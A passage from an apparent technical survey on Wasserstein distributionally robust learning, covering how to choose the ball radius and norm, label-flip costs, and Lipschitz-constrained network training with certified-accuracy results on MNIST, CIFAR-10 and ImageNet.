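Here $M$ is the number of balls of radius $1/n$ needed to cover the set of permitted parameters. The loss must be Lipschitz in the parameters as well as in the data. Suppose there are 10,000 data points and ten parameters, and all data points and parameter vectors have length at most 1. Then $\tau = 8$ is large enough and $\log M$ is at most 99, which gives $r = 0.29$ at 95% confidence. This radius is nearly 30 times $n^{-1/2}$ and gives a heavy penalty for data in a ball of radius 1. The theory is a better guide to how the radius should change with the sample size than to its value.

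The surrogate needs fewer assumptions here than the worst-case risk does. To get a small remainder for the worst-case risk at order 1, An and Gao also require enough of the data to lie where the loss can rise at close to its steepest rate. The surrogate uses the steepest rate everywhere, and the resulting slack makes it easier to prove an upper bound on the true loss.

*Exact Generalization Guarantees for (Regularized) Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Models* (Azizian, Iutzeler and Malick, 2023) gives a bound without the remainder. At order 2, with high probability, the worst-case risk is an upper bound on the true loss for every radius between about $1/\sqrt n$ and roughly half a critical radius. At the critical radius, the opponent can move all the mass to the highest loss for some candidate model, so the worst case no longer depends on the data. The result requires independent data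 from a bounded convex region, with the true distribution away from its edge. The losses must be twice differentiable with bounded, Lipschitz derivatives, and none may be flat over all the data. This description of the critical radius also requires a condition on how the losses behave near their maxima.

The same theorem covers sampling error and a real shift together. If sampling error requires a radius of $r_n$, the bound still holds for every distribution within $\sqrt{r(r - r_n)}$ of the true one. With $r = 0.1$ and $r_n = 0.01$, the bound allows a shift of up to about 0.095.

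Networks of rectified linear units do not have differentiable losses. *Universal generalization guarantees for Wasserstein distributionally robust models* (Le and Malick, 2024) extends the exact bound to these networks and to any continuous transport cost. It assumes independent data from a closed, bounded region, a family of continuous losses of limited complexity, and a positive critical radius. The last condition rules out a model that fits the true distribution perfectly.

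Le and Malick's radius is a limit on the average transport cost. If the cost is the squared distance, a limit of $1/\sqrt n$ corresponds to an order-2 radius of $n^{-1/4}$. For 10,000 points, the limit is 0.01 and the radius is 0.1. The required radius also grows with the complexity of the model family, which for a parametric model is proportional to the square root of the number of parameters. For a million parameters and 10,000 images, $\sqrt{10^6/10^4}$ is 10 before any constants. Some of the constants have no explicit value for deep networks, and Le and Malick leave a practical way of choosing the radius to future work.

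### Radii for a real shift

The size of a shift can't be determined from the training data alone. Data from the new environment help, but they more easily give a lower limit on the distance between the two distributions than an upper one. By the Kantorovich-Rubinstein theorem, if a function has slope at most 1, the difference between its averages under the two distributions is a lower limit. An image's average brightness is such a function when the distance between two images is the largest difference in any pixel. So if average brightness differs by 0.05 between two hospitals' images, their distributions are at least 0.05 apart.

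A guarantee needs an upper limit on the distance between the two sources, and the distance between samples from them is a poor estimate of it. With ten features and 10,000 points each, two samples from the same source are about $n^{-1/10} \approx 0.4$ apart, ignoring constants, so a real shift of 0.1 could easily go unnoticed. Unlabelled data also cannot show whether the relation between features and labels has changed, and no sample from today's source shows what will happen next year. Knowing what causes the shift is sometimes a better guide. For instance, an engineer may know that a camera's brightness drifts by at most 5% between services.

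Cross-validation on data from a single source is meant to find the radius with the lowest expected loss on more data from that source, so it makes no allowance for a shift. In the two-point example from the previous section, held-out data from the same source would be the same two points, and their loss keeps falling as the weight $w$ grows. Cross-validation would therefore choose a radius of zero, even if the data met in use would be shifted by 0.1. Choosing a radius for a shift requires held-out data that contain one, which can be obtained, for example, by training on some hospitals and validating on others. The chosen radius then fits the shifts between those hospitals and is not guaranteed to suit a new one.

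Cross-validation has weaknesses even without a distribution shift. Blanchet, Murthy and Nguyen (2021) warn in *Statistical Analysis of Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Estimators* that using a single held-out set, or leaving out one point at a time, may not select the right regression model even as the sample grows. They also question whether the usual five folds are always appropriate.

Conformal prediction, which uses held-out cases to set a margin of error with a known chance of failure, offers another reference point. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) suggests using it to find a starting value for the radius, but cautions that this value is not generally certified, because it controls one quantile and does not ensure that the ball contains the true distribution. Guo (2026), in *Learning the Center and Radius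 of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets*, trains separate models to predict the ball's centre and radius, then calibrates the radius conformally. In stock-ordering and portfolio problems, some with distribution shifts, this could make the guarantees more reliable, but it did not automatically give smaller radii or better decisions.

### The norm and the scale of the features

A radius has no meaning until the modeller has chosen a distance. Brightening every pixel of a 784-pixel image by 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, is a change of size 0.1 if the norm is the largest change in any pixel, 2.8 if it is Euclidean length, and 78.4 if it is the sum of the changes. A Euclidean radius of 2.8 also allows seven pixels to flip from black to white. A modeller who expects changes in lighting but not stray marks should therefore prefer the largest-change norm, because a radius of 0.1 then allows the brightening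 but excludes a flipped pixel, which is a change of size 1.

The choice of distance determines the regulariser, because the penalty on a linear model is the dual norm of its weights. If distance is measured by the largest change to any pixel, this is the lasso penalty, which favours models that use few pixels. A model that adds up many pixels is vulnerable to a change in lighting, even if each weight is small.

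The penalty also depends on the units of the features. Suppose a linear model uses a person's height in metres with a weight of 3 and their mass in kilograms with a weight of 0.1. The Euclidean penalty is $3.00r$, nearly all of it due to height. If height is in centimetres, the same predictions require weights of 0.03 and 0.1, and the penalty is $0.10r$, mostly due to mass. Retuning $r$ cannot undo this, because the relative penalty on the two features has changed, and training may produce a different model.

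A scale for each feature makes the choice explicit. If $s_j$ is the size of a typical shift in feature $j$, the norm and its dual are

$$\|v\| = \Big(\sum_j (v_j/s_j)^2\Big)^{1/2}, \qquad \|\theta\|_* = \Big(\sum_j s_j^2\,\theta_j^2\Big)^{1/2}.$$

Features that shift more get a heavier penalty. Dividing each feature by its standard deviation, as is common, amounts to assuming that features shift in proportion to their spread in the training data. This is a reasonable default for sampling error but can be badly wrong for a real shift. For example, a patient's age varies widely but is easy to record correctly, while a sensor whose readings vary little may drift.

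In their 2021 tutorial, Blanchet and colleagues point to examples where a distance adapted to the problem improved results on new data, but the effect isn't always large. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues trained support vector machines on standardised data with three different norms. On the Australian credit data, the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well a classifier ranks positive cases above negative ones, was 91.5%, 92.0% and 91.9%. The standard deviations across random splits were 2.2 to 3.2 points.

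### A price for wrong labels

The norm penalty for classifiers assumes that every label is correct. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues relax this by giving a label flip a finite price $\kappa$:

$$d\big((x,y),(x',y')\big) = \|x - x'\| + \kappa\,\mathbf 1[y \ne y'],$$

where the last factor is 1 if the labels differ and 0 otherwise. An opponent who spends the whole budget on labels can flip a share $r/\kappa$ of them. With $r = 0.01$ and $\kappa = 0.25$, that is 4%, so an estimate of the labelling error helps to set the price.

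For logistic regression with unrestricted features, minimising the worst-case risk at order 1 becomes the convex problem

$$\begin{aligned}
\min_{\theta, \lambda, s}\quad & \lambda r + \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n s_i \\
\text{subject to}\quad & \log\big(1 + e^{-y_i \theta^\top x_i}\big) \le s_i, \\
& \log\big(1 + e^{\,y_i \theta^\top x_i}\big) - \kappa\lambda \le s_i \quad \text{for every } i, \\
& \|\theta\|_* \le \lambda.
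\end{aligned}$$

As before, $\lambda$ is the penalty per unit of distance. The variable $s_i$ is the larger of two values: the loss with the recorded label, and the loss with the flipped label minus the penalty for flipping it. The last constraint makes $\lambda$ large enough that moving the features never increases the loss by more than the penalty for moving them.

Flipping a label raises the logistic loss by exactly $y_i\theta^\top x_i$, so we can write the objective as

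$$\hat R(\theta) + \lambda r + \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \max\big(0,\ y_i\theta^\top x_i - \kappa\lambda\big), \qquad \lambda \ge \|\theta\|_*.$$

The new term penalises confident correct predictions, which would have the largest losses if their labels were wrong. When $\lambda = \|\theta\|_*$, it affects only correctly classified points further than $\kappa$ from the decision boundary. If $\kappa$ is infinite, the term vanishes and only the norm penalty remains.

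For the earlier training point, with a score of 2, $\|\theta\|_* = 1$ and $r = 0.5$, the worst-case risk with fixed labels was 0.627. With $\kappa = 1$, the opponent does best to flip the label on half the mass, which uses the whole budget and raises the expected loss by $0.5 \times 2 = 1$, to 1.127. With $\kappa = 2$ or more, flipping is no better than moving the features, so the risk is 0.627 again.

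The Lipschitz surrogate can't replace this worst-case problem. Flipping a label always adds $\kappa$ to the distance, but it changes the loss more the further the point lies from the decision boundary. If the features are unrestricted, the Lipschitz constant in the combined distance is therefore infinite, even though the worst-case risk is finite.

For neural networks with bounded outputs, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues give a finite bound. For an outer loss with constant 1, the penalty is $r$ times the larger of the layer product and $c/\kappa$, where $c$ is the larger of 1 and twice the largest possible output. With outputs between $-1$ and 1 and $\kappa = 0.25$, the penalty is $8r$ for every network whose layer product is below 8, so it does not affect the choice among them.

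Experiments on the weight that the distance gives to changing a label used support vector machines to tell apart similar MNIST digits, in 100 runs with 500 training images each. Of the five weights tried for linear models, from 0.1 to infinity, 0.25 gave the highest test accuracy at every radius. Accuracy also stayed close to its peak over a wider range of radii than with fixed labels (infinite weight), which makes the radius easier to choose. With everything set by cross-validation, a finite weight raised accuracy on 3s and 8s from 95.2% to 97.0% with a polynomial kernel, but only from 97.0% to 97.2% with a Gaussian one. MNIST has few wrong labels, so the gain probably comes from the penalty on overconfidence.

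### Shifts that the ball misdescribes

Some important shifts are large in every norm on raw inputs, and others don't move data points at all. A grey-scale photograph of an animal might have 10,000 pixels, 8,000 of them background. Changing each background pixel by 0.3 moves the image a Euclidean distance of 26.8. Changing each of the animal's pixels by 0.3 moves it only 13.4, but may turn the animal into a different one. At order $\infty$, a ball large enough to give every image a new background therefore also allows every animal to be replaced while its label stays the same. Training against such a ball penalises the model for responding to the animal, which is what it should respond to.

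Changes in subgroup shares cause a different problem. Suppose 90% of the patients in a sample belong to one group and 10% to another, and the two groups form tight clusters a distance of 10 apart. If the shares become equal, 40% of the mass has to move a distance of 10, so the new distribution is about 4 away in order-1 Wasserstein distance. A ball of that radius also allows every patient's features to move by 4, almost to the midpoint between the groups, although the actual shift creates no new kinds of patient. If the average loss is 0.1 in the large group and 0.9 in the small one, the overall average rises from 0.18 to 0.5, regardless of the loss between the clusters. A ball containing only reweightings of the training points, such as one based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, describes this kind of shift better, as does a direct worst case over the group shares.

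If labels cannot change, every distribution in the ball has the original proportions of labels, so no radius is large enough to cover a disease becoming twice as frequent. With a finite distance between labels, a large enough ball includes the new distribution, but this treats the extra cases as labelling errors or as altered healthy patients.

One remedy for images is to measure distance between features that a trained network computes, as Cranko and colleagues did for CIFAR-10. If those features depend little on the background, changing the background moves an image only a short distance. A radius in feature space cannot guarantee that this holds for backgrounds absent from the network's training data, so the modeller has to assume it.

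## Training with the regulariser and what it costs in accuracy

Standard solvers can minimise the surrogate directly for a linear model, but training a neural network requires a substitute for the Lipschitz constant that is easy to compute at every update. Researchers penalise the norms of the layers, cap each layer's constant, or penalise steep changes between nearby data points. For networks with one hidden layer, they can also use convex optimisation. The measured accuracy loss ranges from zero on handwritten digits to more than twenty percentage points on large photo datasets.

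### Penalising the layer norms

Suppose the labels are fixed and the outer loss and the activation functions all have a constant of 1. The bound that Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues give for a network with $M$ layers is then

$$R_r(\theta) \le \hat R(\theta) + r \prod_{m=1}^{M} \|W_m\|,$$

where $\|W_m\|$ is the norm of layer $m$'s weight matrix. The bound holds for all weights, so it is valid wherever training stops. But the product is awkward to minimise. It is not convex in the weights, and the pressure on each layer depends on all the others. With norms of 1, 2 and 5, the derivative of the product is 10 with respect to the first norm and 2 with respect to the last.

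Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues therefore also consider a penalty on the sum of the norms, $\bar r \sum_m \|W_m\|$, which is convex. They prove that some weight $\bar r$ is large enough to make the minimum of the penalised objective an upper bound on the lowest worst-case risk, but they give no formula for that weight. If no layer norm exceeds $B$, the product of the norms is at most $B^{M-1}$ times the smallest norm, so $\bar r = rB^{M-1}/M$ is enough. For ten layers and $B = 2$, this weight is $51.2r$, and a network whose norms are all 1 would have a penalty of $512r$ instead of $r$. In the experiments, they choose the weight using validation data, so it no longer corresponds to a known radius.

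The sum also penalises large constants only weakly. In a ReLU network without bias terms, doubling one layer's weights and halving the next layer's leaves the predictions unchanged. Training can therefore rescale the layers until their norms are equal, which gives the lowest sum for a given product $P$, $M P^{1/M}$. For ten layers with equal norms, reducing the product from 1,024 to 1 only halves the sum, from 20 to 10.

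Each update has two steps. An ordinary gradient step on the loss at a random training point turns the weights of layer $m$ into some matrix $V_m$. A proximal step then balances a low norm against staying close to $V_m$:

$$W_m \leftarrow \arg\min_{W}\ \eta \bar r \|W\| + \tfrac12 \|W - V_m\|_F^2.$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, and the last term is half the sum of the squared changes to the entries. For Euclidean distance, the norm is the matrix's largest singular value. Singular values are the factors by which a matrix stretches vectors along its main directions. The solution lowers the largest singular values to a common ceiling and leaves the others unchanged. For example, if the singular values are 3 and 1 and $\eta \bar r = 1$, they become 2 and 1, and the expression being minimised equals 2.5.

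Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues give a different formula, which subtracts the same amount from every singular value and stops at zero. In the example, this gives singular values of 2 and 0, for which the expression equals 3, so the formula does not solve the stated problem. It is correct for a penalty on the sum of the singular values, which also pushes the small ones to zero.

Either version requires a singular value decomposition of each matrix, which takes operations proportional to the cube of the layer's width. If distance is measured as the sum of the absolute changes or the largest single change, the step needs only sorting and a one-dimensional search. Because the loss is not convex in the weights, none of these updates is guaranteed to reach the best network.

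LiResNet, a residual network designed for certification, estimates the norm of each block by power iteration and penalises the product itself in its loss. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, report that on ImageNet this calculation occasionally overflows in the 16-bit arithmetic that makes large-scale training fast, so they had to train LiResNet with 32-bit numbers.

### Capping each layer

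Training can also cap the Lipschitz constant directly. If every layer has a constant of at most 1, so does the network, and multiplying its scores by $L$ changes the cap to $L$. For an outer loss with a constant of 1, the surrogate is then at most $\hat R(\theta) + rL$. Since $rL$ is fixed, training only has to reduce the sample average $\hat R(\theta)$. Any model that minimises the surrogate also has the lowest sample average among models whose constants are no larger than its own, because a model with a lower average and no larger constant would have a lower surrogate. The user does not know that constant in advance, so they have to tune $L$ instead of $r$.

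Spectral normalisation divides each weight matrix by an estimate of its largest singular value. This caps the largest singular value at 1, provided the estimate is not too low. One round of power iteration adds two matrix-vector multiplications per weight matrix to each update. The method also leaves the other singular values below 1, and the resulting loss of signal accumulates over the layers. For example, ten layers with aligned singular directions and singular values of 1 and 0.5 shrink signals in the second direction by a factor of 1,024.

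Square orthogonal matrices avoid this because all their singular values are 1, so they preserve the length of every vector. If the activation function also preserves length, such as the absolute value, the whole network has a slope of 1 in every direction at almost every input, so the product of the layer constants is exact. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) traces this kind of design to Anil and colleagues and uses it in a network that assigns a class to every pixel of an image.

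An ordinary gradient step does not keep a matrix orthogonal, so training needs a way to preserve or restore orthogonality. Luo and colleagues describe three methods, including the matrix exponential and the Cayley transform. Both can start from any square matrix $V$, with $B = V - V^\top$. The matrix exponential, $I + B + B^2/2 + \dots$, is always orthogonal, so training can adjust $V$ freely. With two features, the exponential is a rotation and training adjusts its angle. The Cayley transform, $(I + B/2)(I - B/2)^{-1}$, replaces the infinite series with one matrix inverse, but it cannot produce an orthogonal matrix with an eigenvalue of $-1$, such as one that flips the sign of a single coordinate.

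Björck's method starts from an arbitrary matrix of full rank and repeats the update

$$W \leftarrow W\big(I + \tfrac12 (I - W^\top W)\big).$$

A singular value of 0.8 becomes 0.944 after one round and 0.995 after two. If all the singular values start below $\sqrt3$, none exceeds 1 after the first round, so the cap still holds if the iteration stops early.

Hu and colleagues update the orthogonal matrices in their network, LipNeXt, more directly. They multiply each one by the exponential of a small matrix of the same type as $B$, which gives another orthogonal matrix. Because each step is small, a few terms of the exponential's series are enough, so the method adds at most five matrix multiplications per update. A singular value decomposition at the end of each pass through the data removes the accumulated error. On eight H100 processors, one pass through ImageNet took 8.9 minutes for a LipNeXt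 with a billion parameters, 5.3 minutes for a LiResNet with 51 million, and 10.5 minutes for BRONet, an earlier orthogonal network, with 86 million.

The cap also provides a certificate for each prediction. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, give a formula that for Euclidean distance reads

$$c(x) = \frac{\text{highest score} - \text{second-highest score}}{\sqrt2\, L}.$$

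A change to the input shorter than $c(x)$ cannot alter the predicted class, and computing $c(x)$ takes a single pass through the network. Brau and colleagues emphasise that training must also produce large gaps between the scores, since knowing the constant is not enough. Certified accuracy at radius $\epsilon$ is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly with $c(x) \ge \epsilon$.

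Certified accuracy also gives a lower bound on worst-case accuracy over a Wasserstein ball around the test images. At order 1 with radius $r$, the opponent can move at most a share $r/\epsilon$ of the mass a distance of $\epsilon$ or more. With fixed labels, the worst-case accuracy is therefore at least the certified accuracy at $\epsilon$ minus $r/\epsilon$. The same bound follows from the Lipschitz surrogate for a loss that is 1 on misclassified images and, on correctly classified images, falls linearly from 1 to 0 as $c(x)$ rises from 0 to $\epsilon$.

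### Penalising steep changes near the data

A method that works with any network compares each training point with a random neighbour. Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, apply it to the embedding $\phi$, the part of a network that turns an image into a short list of features for the final classifier. They add Gaussian noise to each training image $x_i$ to get a neighbour $x_i'$, and penalise

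$$\sum_i \Big[ \|\phi(x_i) - \phi(x_i')\|^2 - L^2 \|x_i - x_i'\|^2 \Big]_+ ,$$

where $[\cdot]_+$ is zero unless the expression inside is positive. Each update processes one extra image per training image, so it takes roughly twice as long as ordinary training.

The penalty does not guarantee a bound on the Lipschitz constant, because a random direction is rarely the steepest one. Suppose an embedding of 784-pixel images has slope $s$ in one direction and is flat in all the others. Its root-mean-square slope in random directions is then $s/\sqrt{784} = s/28$. Such an embedding with a true constant of 0.9 would therefore typically satisfy Khan and colleagues' limit of $L = 0.032$. Even among the sampled pairs, a quarter on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10 still exceeded this limit after training.

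If the embedding satisfied the limit everywhere, and the final classifier's decision could not change within $\epsilon$ of $\phi(x)$, the whole model's decision could not change within $\epsilon/L$ of $x$. A smaller $L$ does not automatically increase this radius. Shrinking the embedding by a factor of ten divides $L$ by ten, but it also brings the classes ten times closer together, which divides $\epsilon$ by ten and leaves the radius unchanged.

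### Convex training of shallow networks

In *Convex training of Lipschitz-regularized shallow neural networks*, Yin and Lesage-Landry (2026) improve a network already trained by another method. The network has one hidden layer of ReLUs. They minimise the squared error plus a multiple of the squared Lipschitz bound from the semidefinite program LipSDP.

The method records which training points switch each hidden unit on, then holds these patterns and the output weights fixed. This makes the predictions on the training points linear in the hidden weights, so the squared error is convex. Linear inequalities on the hidden weights keep the patterns unchanged. LipSDP's matrix condition is also convex in the hidden weights when its multipliers, one per hidden unit, are fixed. The method alternates between solving for the best hidden weights and recomputing the multipliers.

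The original network satisfies all the constraints, so the objective cannot rise. The method finds the best hidden weights for the given patterns, output weights and multipliers, but other patterns might allow a better network. In tests on five regression data sets, the objective was on average 4% to 7% lower than with an earlier iterative method. When the solver used only a random half of the patterns, the guarantee no longer applied, and the objective was between 4% and 109% higher than with the earlier method.

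Although the squared loss has no finite Lipschitz constant, this kind of objective still bounds a worst-case risk. Write $K$ for the constant of the network's output. By the triangle inequality used earlier for linear models, the worst-case squared error at order 2 with fixed labels is at most $(\sqrt{\hat R(\theta)} + rK)^2$. For any penalty weight $\beta > 0$, this gives

$$R_r(\theta) \le \Big(1 + \frac{r^2}{\beta}\Big)\big(\hat R(\theta) + \beta K^2\big).$$

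Minimising the mean squared error plus $\beta K^2$ therefore minimises an upper bound on the worst-case risk at every radius, but the bound is tight only if $\beta$ suits the radius.

The convex problem grows quickly. With 10,000 MNIST images and 100 hidden units, it would have about 78,500 weights and a million linear inequalities. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin, 2025) reduces the computation needed for a similar matrix condition by imposing it layer by layer on random low-dimensional subspaces, and reports competitive accuracy on data sets up to ImageNet. The condition can still fail outside the sampled subspaces, so the sampled constraints alone do not prove that the network stays within the Lipschitz cap.

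### Whether a small constant has to cost accuracy

Capping the Lipschitz constant need not reduce accuracy, because a classifier's scores can be scaled down to meet the cap without changing any predicted class. Requiring predictions to stay the same within a given radius of each input is more demanding, but a classifier can do this and still be accurate if the classes are far enough apart.

Write $d(x, A)$ for the distance from $x$ to the nearest possible member of class $A$, define $d(x, B)$ in the same way, and let

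$$f(x) = \tfrac12\big[d(x, B) - d(x, A)\big].$$

Moving $x$ by $t$ changes each distance by at most $t$, so the Lipschitz constant of $f$ is at most 1. If every member of $A$ is at least $2s$ from every member of $B$, then $f$ is at least $s$ on $A$ and at most $-s$ on $B$. The sign of $f$ therefore gives the correct class at every point of $A$ and $B$, and moving a point by less than $s$ cannot change that sign. Leino and colleagues use a similar construction for a finite set of points.

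Image data almost certainly meet this condition at the radii researchers usually certify. A Euclidean radius of 36/255, or about 0.14, requires a separation of 0.28. Spread over the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image, that is a typical difference of about 0.5% of the colour range per value. Two photographs of different things would hardly ever match that closely, unless the same picture appears twice with different labels. For a radius of 1 on ImageNet photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, the figure is also about 0.5%. Overlap between classes therefore can't explain much of the accuracy that networks lose at these radii.

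Minimising the surrogate may not find such a classifier even when one exists. Suppose every data point is exactly $s$ from the boundary and the loss is the hinge loss. The score $f(x)/s$ has zero loss at every point and a Lipschitz constant of $1/s$, so its surrogate is $r/s$. A constant score of 0 has a surrogate of 1. If the classes are $2.2r$ apart, then $s = 1.1r$ and the perfect classifier's surrogate is 0.91, only slightly lower than the constant score's. Overestimating the Lipschitz constant by 20% raises the perfect classifier's surrogate to 1.09, so the constant score then has the lower surrogate.

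The construction also uses every possible member of each class, but training has only a sample. If the construction uses only the training points, $f$ becomes the nearest-neighbour rule, which classifies the sample perfectly but may do badly on new images. Khan and colleagues note that Euclidean distance between images is a poor guide to their class. Training has to find a better function from limited data while staying within the cap. Cross-entropy loss can make this harder because it keeps falling as scores rise on points that are already correct, and under a cap, raising those scores may worsen the fit on harder points.

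### Measured accuracy

For linear models, the regulariser often improves accuracy on new data. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues trained support vector machines on ten small data sets with and without a Euclidean norm penalty, choosing its weight by cross-validation. The penalty raised the area under the ROC curve on eight of the ten and lowered it on one. The average rose from 81.1% to 82.2%, and half of that gain came from a single data set.

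Their neural network experiment gives little evidence of how much the regulariser reduces accuracy, because it had no unregularised network for comparison. They took AlexNet, a network trained on ImageNet, and retrained only its last layer to recognise 20 kinds of object in the PASCAL VOC 2007 photographs. Mean average precision, which measures how well a model ranks images that contain an object above those that do not, was 71.2% with the spectral norm penalty and between 70.4% and 70.9% with four other penalties. The spectral penalty gave the best result of the five for ten kinds of object and the worst for six. The experiment also included no attack, and the penalty limited sensitivity only to AlexNet's features, not to pixels. If the code follows the published proximal formula, the "spectral" results are for a penalty on the sum of the singular values.

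Cranko and colleagues compared kernel machines under a Lipschitz cap with two Parseval networks, which keep their weight matrices close to orthogonal. Both networks had three hidden layers of 1,024 units. One used ReLUs and the other used MaxMin, which sorts pairs of values and so preserves length. They tested the models on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and features computed from CIFAR-10. A Gaussian kernel machine was more accurate under attack than both networks on all three, while one with an inverse kernel only matched the ReLU network.

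For Euclidean attacks of length 1 to 6, every model had a cap of 100, so a change of length 1 could alter the scores by up to 100. The cap is useful as a certificate only if the gaps between scores are larger than that. The results therefore depend on the strength of the attacks. Cranko and colleagues found that random changes were much weaker than their attack and that changes of unlimited size nearly always succeeded, which suggests that the attack was working. They did not include an unconstrained model.

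Khan and colleagues trained the same small networks with and without their penalty. Their most robust design on MNIST and CIFAR-10 assigns an image to the class with the nearest prototype in the embedding. A prototype is an adjustable example image. The table gives their results for this design and Hu and colleagues' results for LipNeXt. Radii marked "per pixel" limit the change to each pixel, and the others limit the Euclidean length of the whole change.

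| Data and model | Clean accuracy, unconstrained | Clean accuracy, constrained | Constrained accuracy at a stated radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small network with prototypes | 97.8% | 98.1% | 53% under attack at 0.20 per pixel |
| CIFAR-10, small network with prototypes | 79.2% | 76.5% | – |
| Imagenette, small network with prototypes | 76.4% | 67.2% | 11% under a one-step attack at 0.067 per pixel |
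| CIFAR-10, LipNeXt, 256 million parameters | – | 85.0% | 73.2% certified at 0.14, 43.3% at 0.42 |
| CIFAR-10, same network, extra generated images | – | 88.2% | 79.2% certified at 0.14, 54.9% at 0.42 |
| CIFAR-10, LipNeXt, 512 million parameters, extra generated images | – | 92.7% | 81.7% certified at 0.14, 55.8% at 0.42 |
| ImageNet, LipNeXt, 2 billion parameters, trained for radius 0.14 | – | 57.0% | 41.2% certified at 0.14 |
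| ImageNet, LipNeXt, 2 billion parameters, trained for radius 1 | – | 41.0% | 22.4% certified at 1 |

On MNIST, the penalty did not lower accuracy, and the constrained model still classified 53% of images correctly under an attack that reduced every unconstrained model's accuracy to almost zero. On CIFAR-10, the penalty lowered accuracy by 2.7 points. It helped against small per-pixel attacks, but the average Euclidean change needed to fool the prototype model was 0.194 with or without it. Accuracy fell most on Imagenette, a set of ten easily recognised ImageNet classes. Khan and colleagues attribute that drop to slower convergence, since both versions trained for 50 passes through the data. If they are right, longer training would recover some of the accuracy.

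Yin and Lesage-Landry measured regression error under attacks of size 0, 0.1 and 0.2, using networks with 100 hidden units. In eight combinations of data set and starting network, across four data sets, their method alone had the lowest median error at all three sizes. In those cases robustness did not reduce clean accuracy, though the networks and data sets were small.

Hu and colleagues compare LipNeXt only with other Lipschitz networks, and it outperforms most of them in both clean and certified accuracy. Networks without a Lipschitz cap are still more accurate. Two of the networks that Le and colleagues attacked have clean accuracies of 93.7% on CIFAR-10 and 78.6% on ImageNet, even though they were trained to resist attacks. Networks trained for accuracy alone, with extra data, have passed 99% on CIFAR-10 and 90% on ImageNet. The gap between capped and uncapped networks is therefore at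 least 1 point on CIFAR-10 and at least 21 on ImageNet, though these networks also differ in design and training data.

The LipNeXt results suggest that limited data is one cause. Adding generated images to the CIFAR-10 training set raised the 256-million-parameter network's clean accuracy by 3.2 points and its certified accuracy at 0.42 by 11.6 points. Without those images, increasing the network from 64 to 256 million parameters raised clean accuracy from 81.5% to 85.0% but lowered certified accuracy at 0.42 from 45.9% to 43.3%. Hu and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting on a small data set.

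Accuracy also depends on network size. On 400 of the ImageNet classes, making the layers four times as wide raised clean accuracy from 40.5% to 51.7% and certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%, with no sign of levelling off.

A large part of the accuracy loss on ImageNet comes from the training objective rather than the cap. The two networks in the table have the same architecture and the same cap of 1, but different training settings, mainly the radius used in the loss function. The network trained for a radius of 1 has clean accuracy 16 points lower than the one trained for 0.14.

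Whether training uses a penalty or a hard cap seems to matter less. With generated images on CIFAR-10, a Lipschitz-regularised network reached 86.7% clean accuracy and 54.2% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.42, compared with 87.2% and 54.5% for the most accurate earlier network with orthogonal layers.

The certified radii are small. Changing every colour value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, a standard limit for attacks, moves it a Euclidean distance of 1.74, about four times the largest radius in the table for that data set. The guarantees over a Wasserstein ball are weaker. For the 512-million-parameter network at order 1 and radius 0.02, the certified accuracy of 81.7% at 0.14 guarantees a worst-case accuracy of at least $81.7\% - 14.2\% = 67.5\%$. At radius 0.1, the best guarantee is only 33%, which comes from the certified accuracy of 68.6% at 0.28.

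### Transformers

Dot-product attention has no finite Lipschitz constant on unrestricted inputs, so a transformer whose Lipschitz constant is capped must either replace attention or restrict its inputs. LipNeXt replaces it with shifts, which move some of the features at each position to neighbouring positions. This passes information across the image without changing the distance between any two inputs. Hu and colleagues show that a convolution that acts on each feature separately and wraps around the edges of the image preserves all distances only when its kernel has a single non-zero entry, equal to 1 or $-1$. Such a convolution is a shift, possibly with a change of sign.

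*Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) keeps the attention mechanism and limits the weight matrices throughout training. It proves that capping the singular values bounds the weights under the optimiser Muon, whose updates have a controlled spectral norm, but there is no such proof for the more common AdamW. The method trained language models with 145 million parameters and no layer normalisation to competitive performance on the NanoGPT speedrun, a benchmark for training small language models quickly.

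A network can have a large Lipschitz constant even when its weights are limited. A residual block can have a constant of 2 even if its branch has a constant of 1, so a transformer with 12 layers and two such blocks per layer could have a bound of $2^{24}$, or about 17 million. Averaging the input and the branch instead of adding them keeps the block's constant at 1, but it halves the contribution of each branch. A constrained transformer can therefore match an ordinary one in accuracy and still have an enforced bound far too large to certify a prediction.

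## Gradient penalties and adversarial training, and when each method is worth using

The Lipschitz surrogate replaces the opponent's search with the steepest slope of the loss anywhere. Other methods train against the same worst case but use more information about the loss near the data. A gradient penalty uses the slopes at the training points. The method of Sinha and colleagues searches around each point and subtracts a penalty for distance, with a fixed weight. Adversarial training searches within a set distance of each point. Some of these methods overestimate the worst-case risk and others underestimate it, which affects both what a user can certify and which models training selects.

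### Slopes at the training points

When the order $p$ is above 1 and the radius $r$ is small, the amount by which the opponent can raise the average loss depends mainly on the slopes at the data. Let $g_i = \|\nabla \ell(\theta; z_i)\|_*$ be the slope at training point $i$, and let $t_i$ be the distance the opponent moves that point. Moving every point in its steepest direction raises the average loss by about $\frac1n \sum_i g_i t_i$, and the ball requires $\frac1n \sum_i t_i^p \le r^p$. By Hölder's inequality, the largest rise is $r\big(\frac1n\sum_i g_i^q\big)^{1/q}$ with $\frac1p + \frac1q = 1$, which is the small-radius formula given earlier. The opponent achieves it by making $t_i$ proportional to $g_i^{q-1}$. Training with a gradient penalty minimises the average loss on the sample plus this rise.

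Suppose two training points have slopes of 3 and 1. At order 2, the opponent moves them by $1.34r$ and $0.45r$, and the penalty is $2.24r$. At order $\infty$, both move by $r$, and the penalty is $2r$. The Lipschitz penalty is at least $3r$, because the steepest slope anywhere is at least the steepest slope at the training points.

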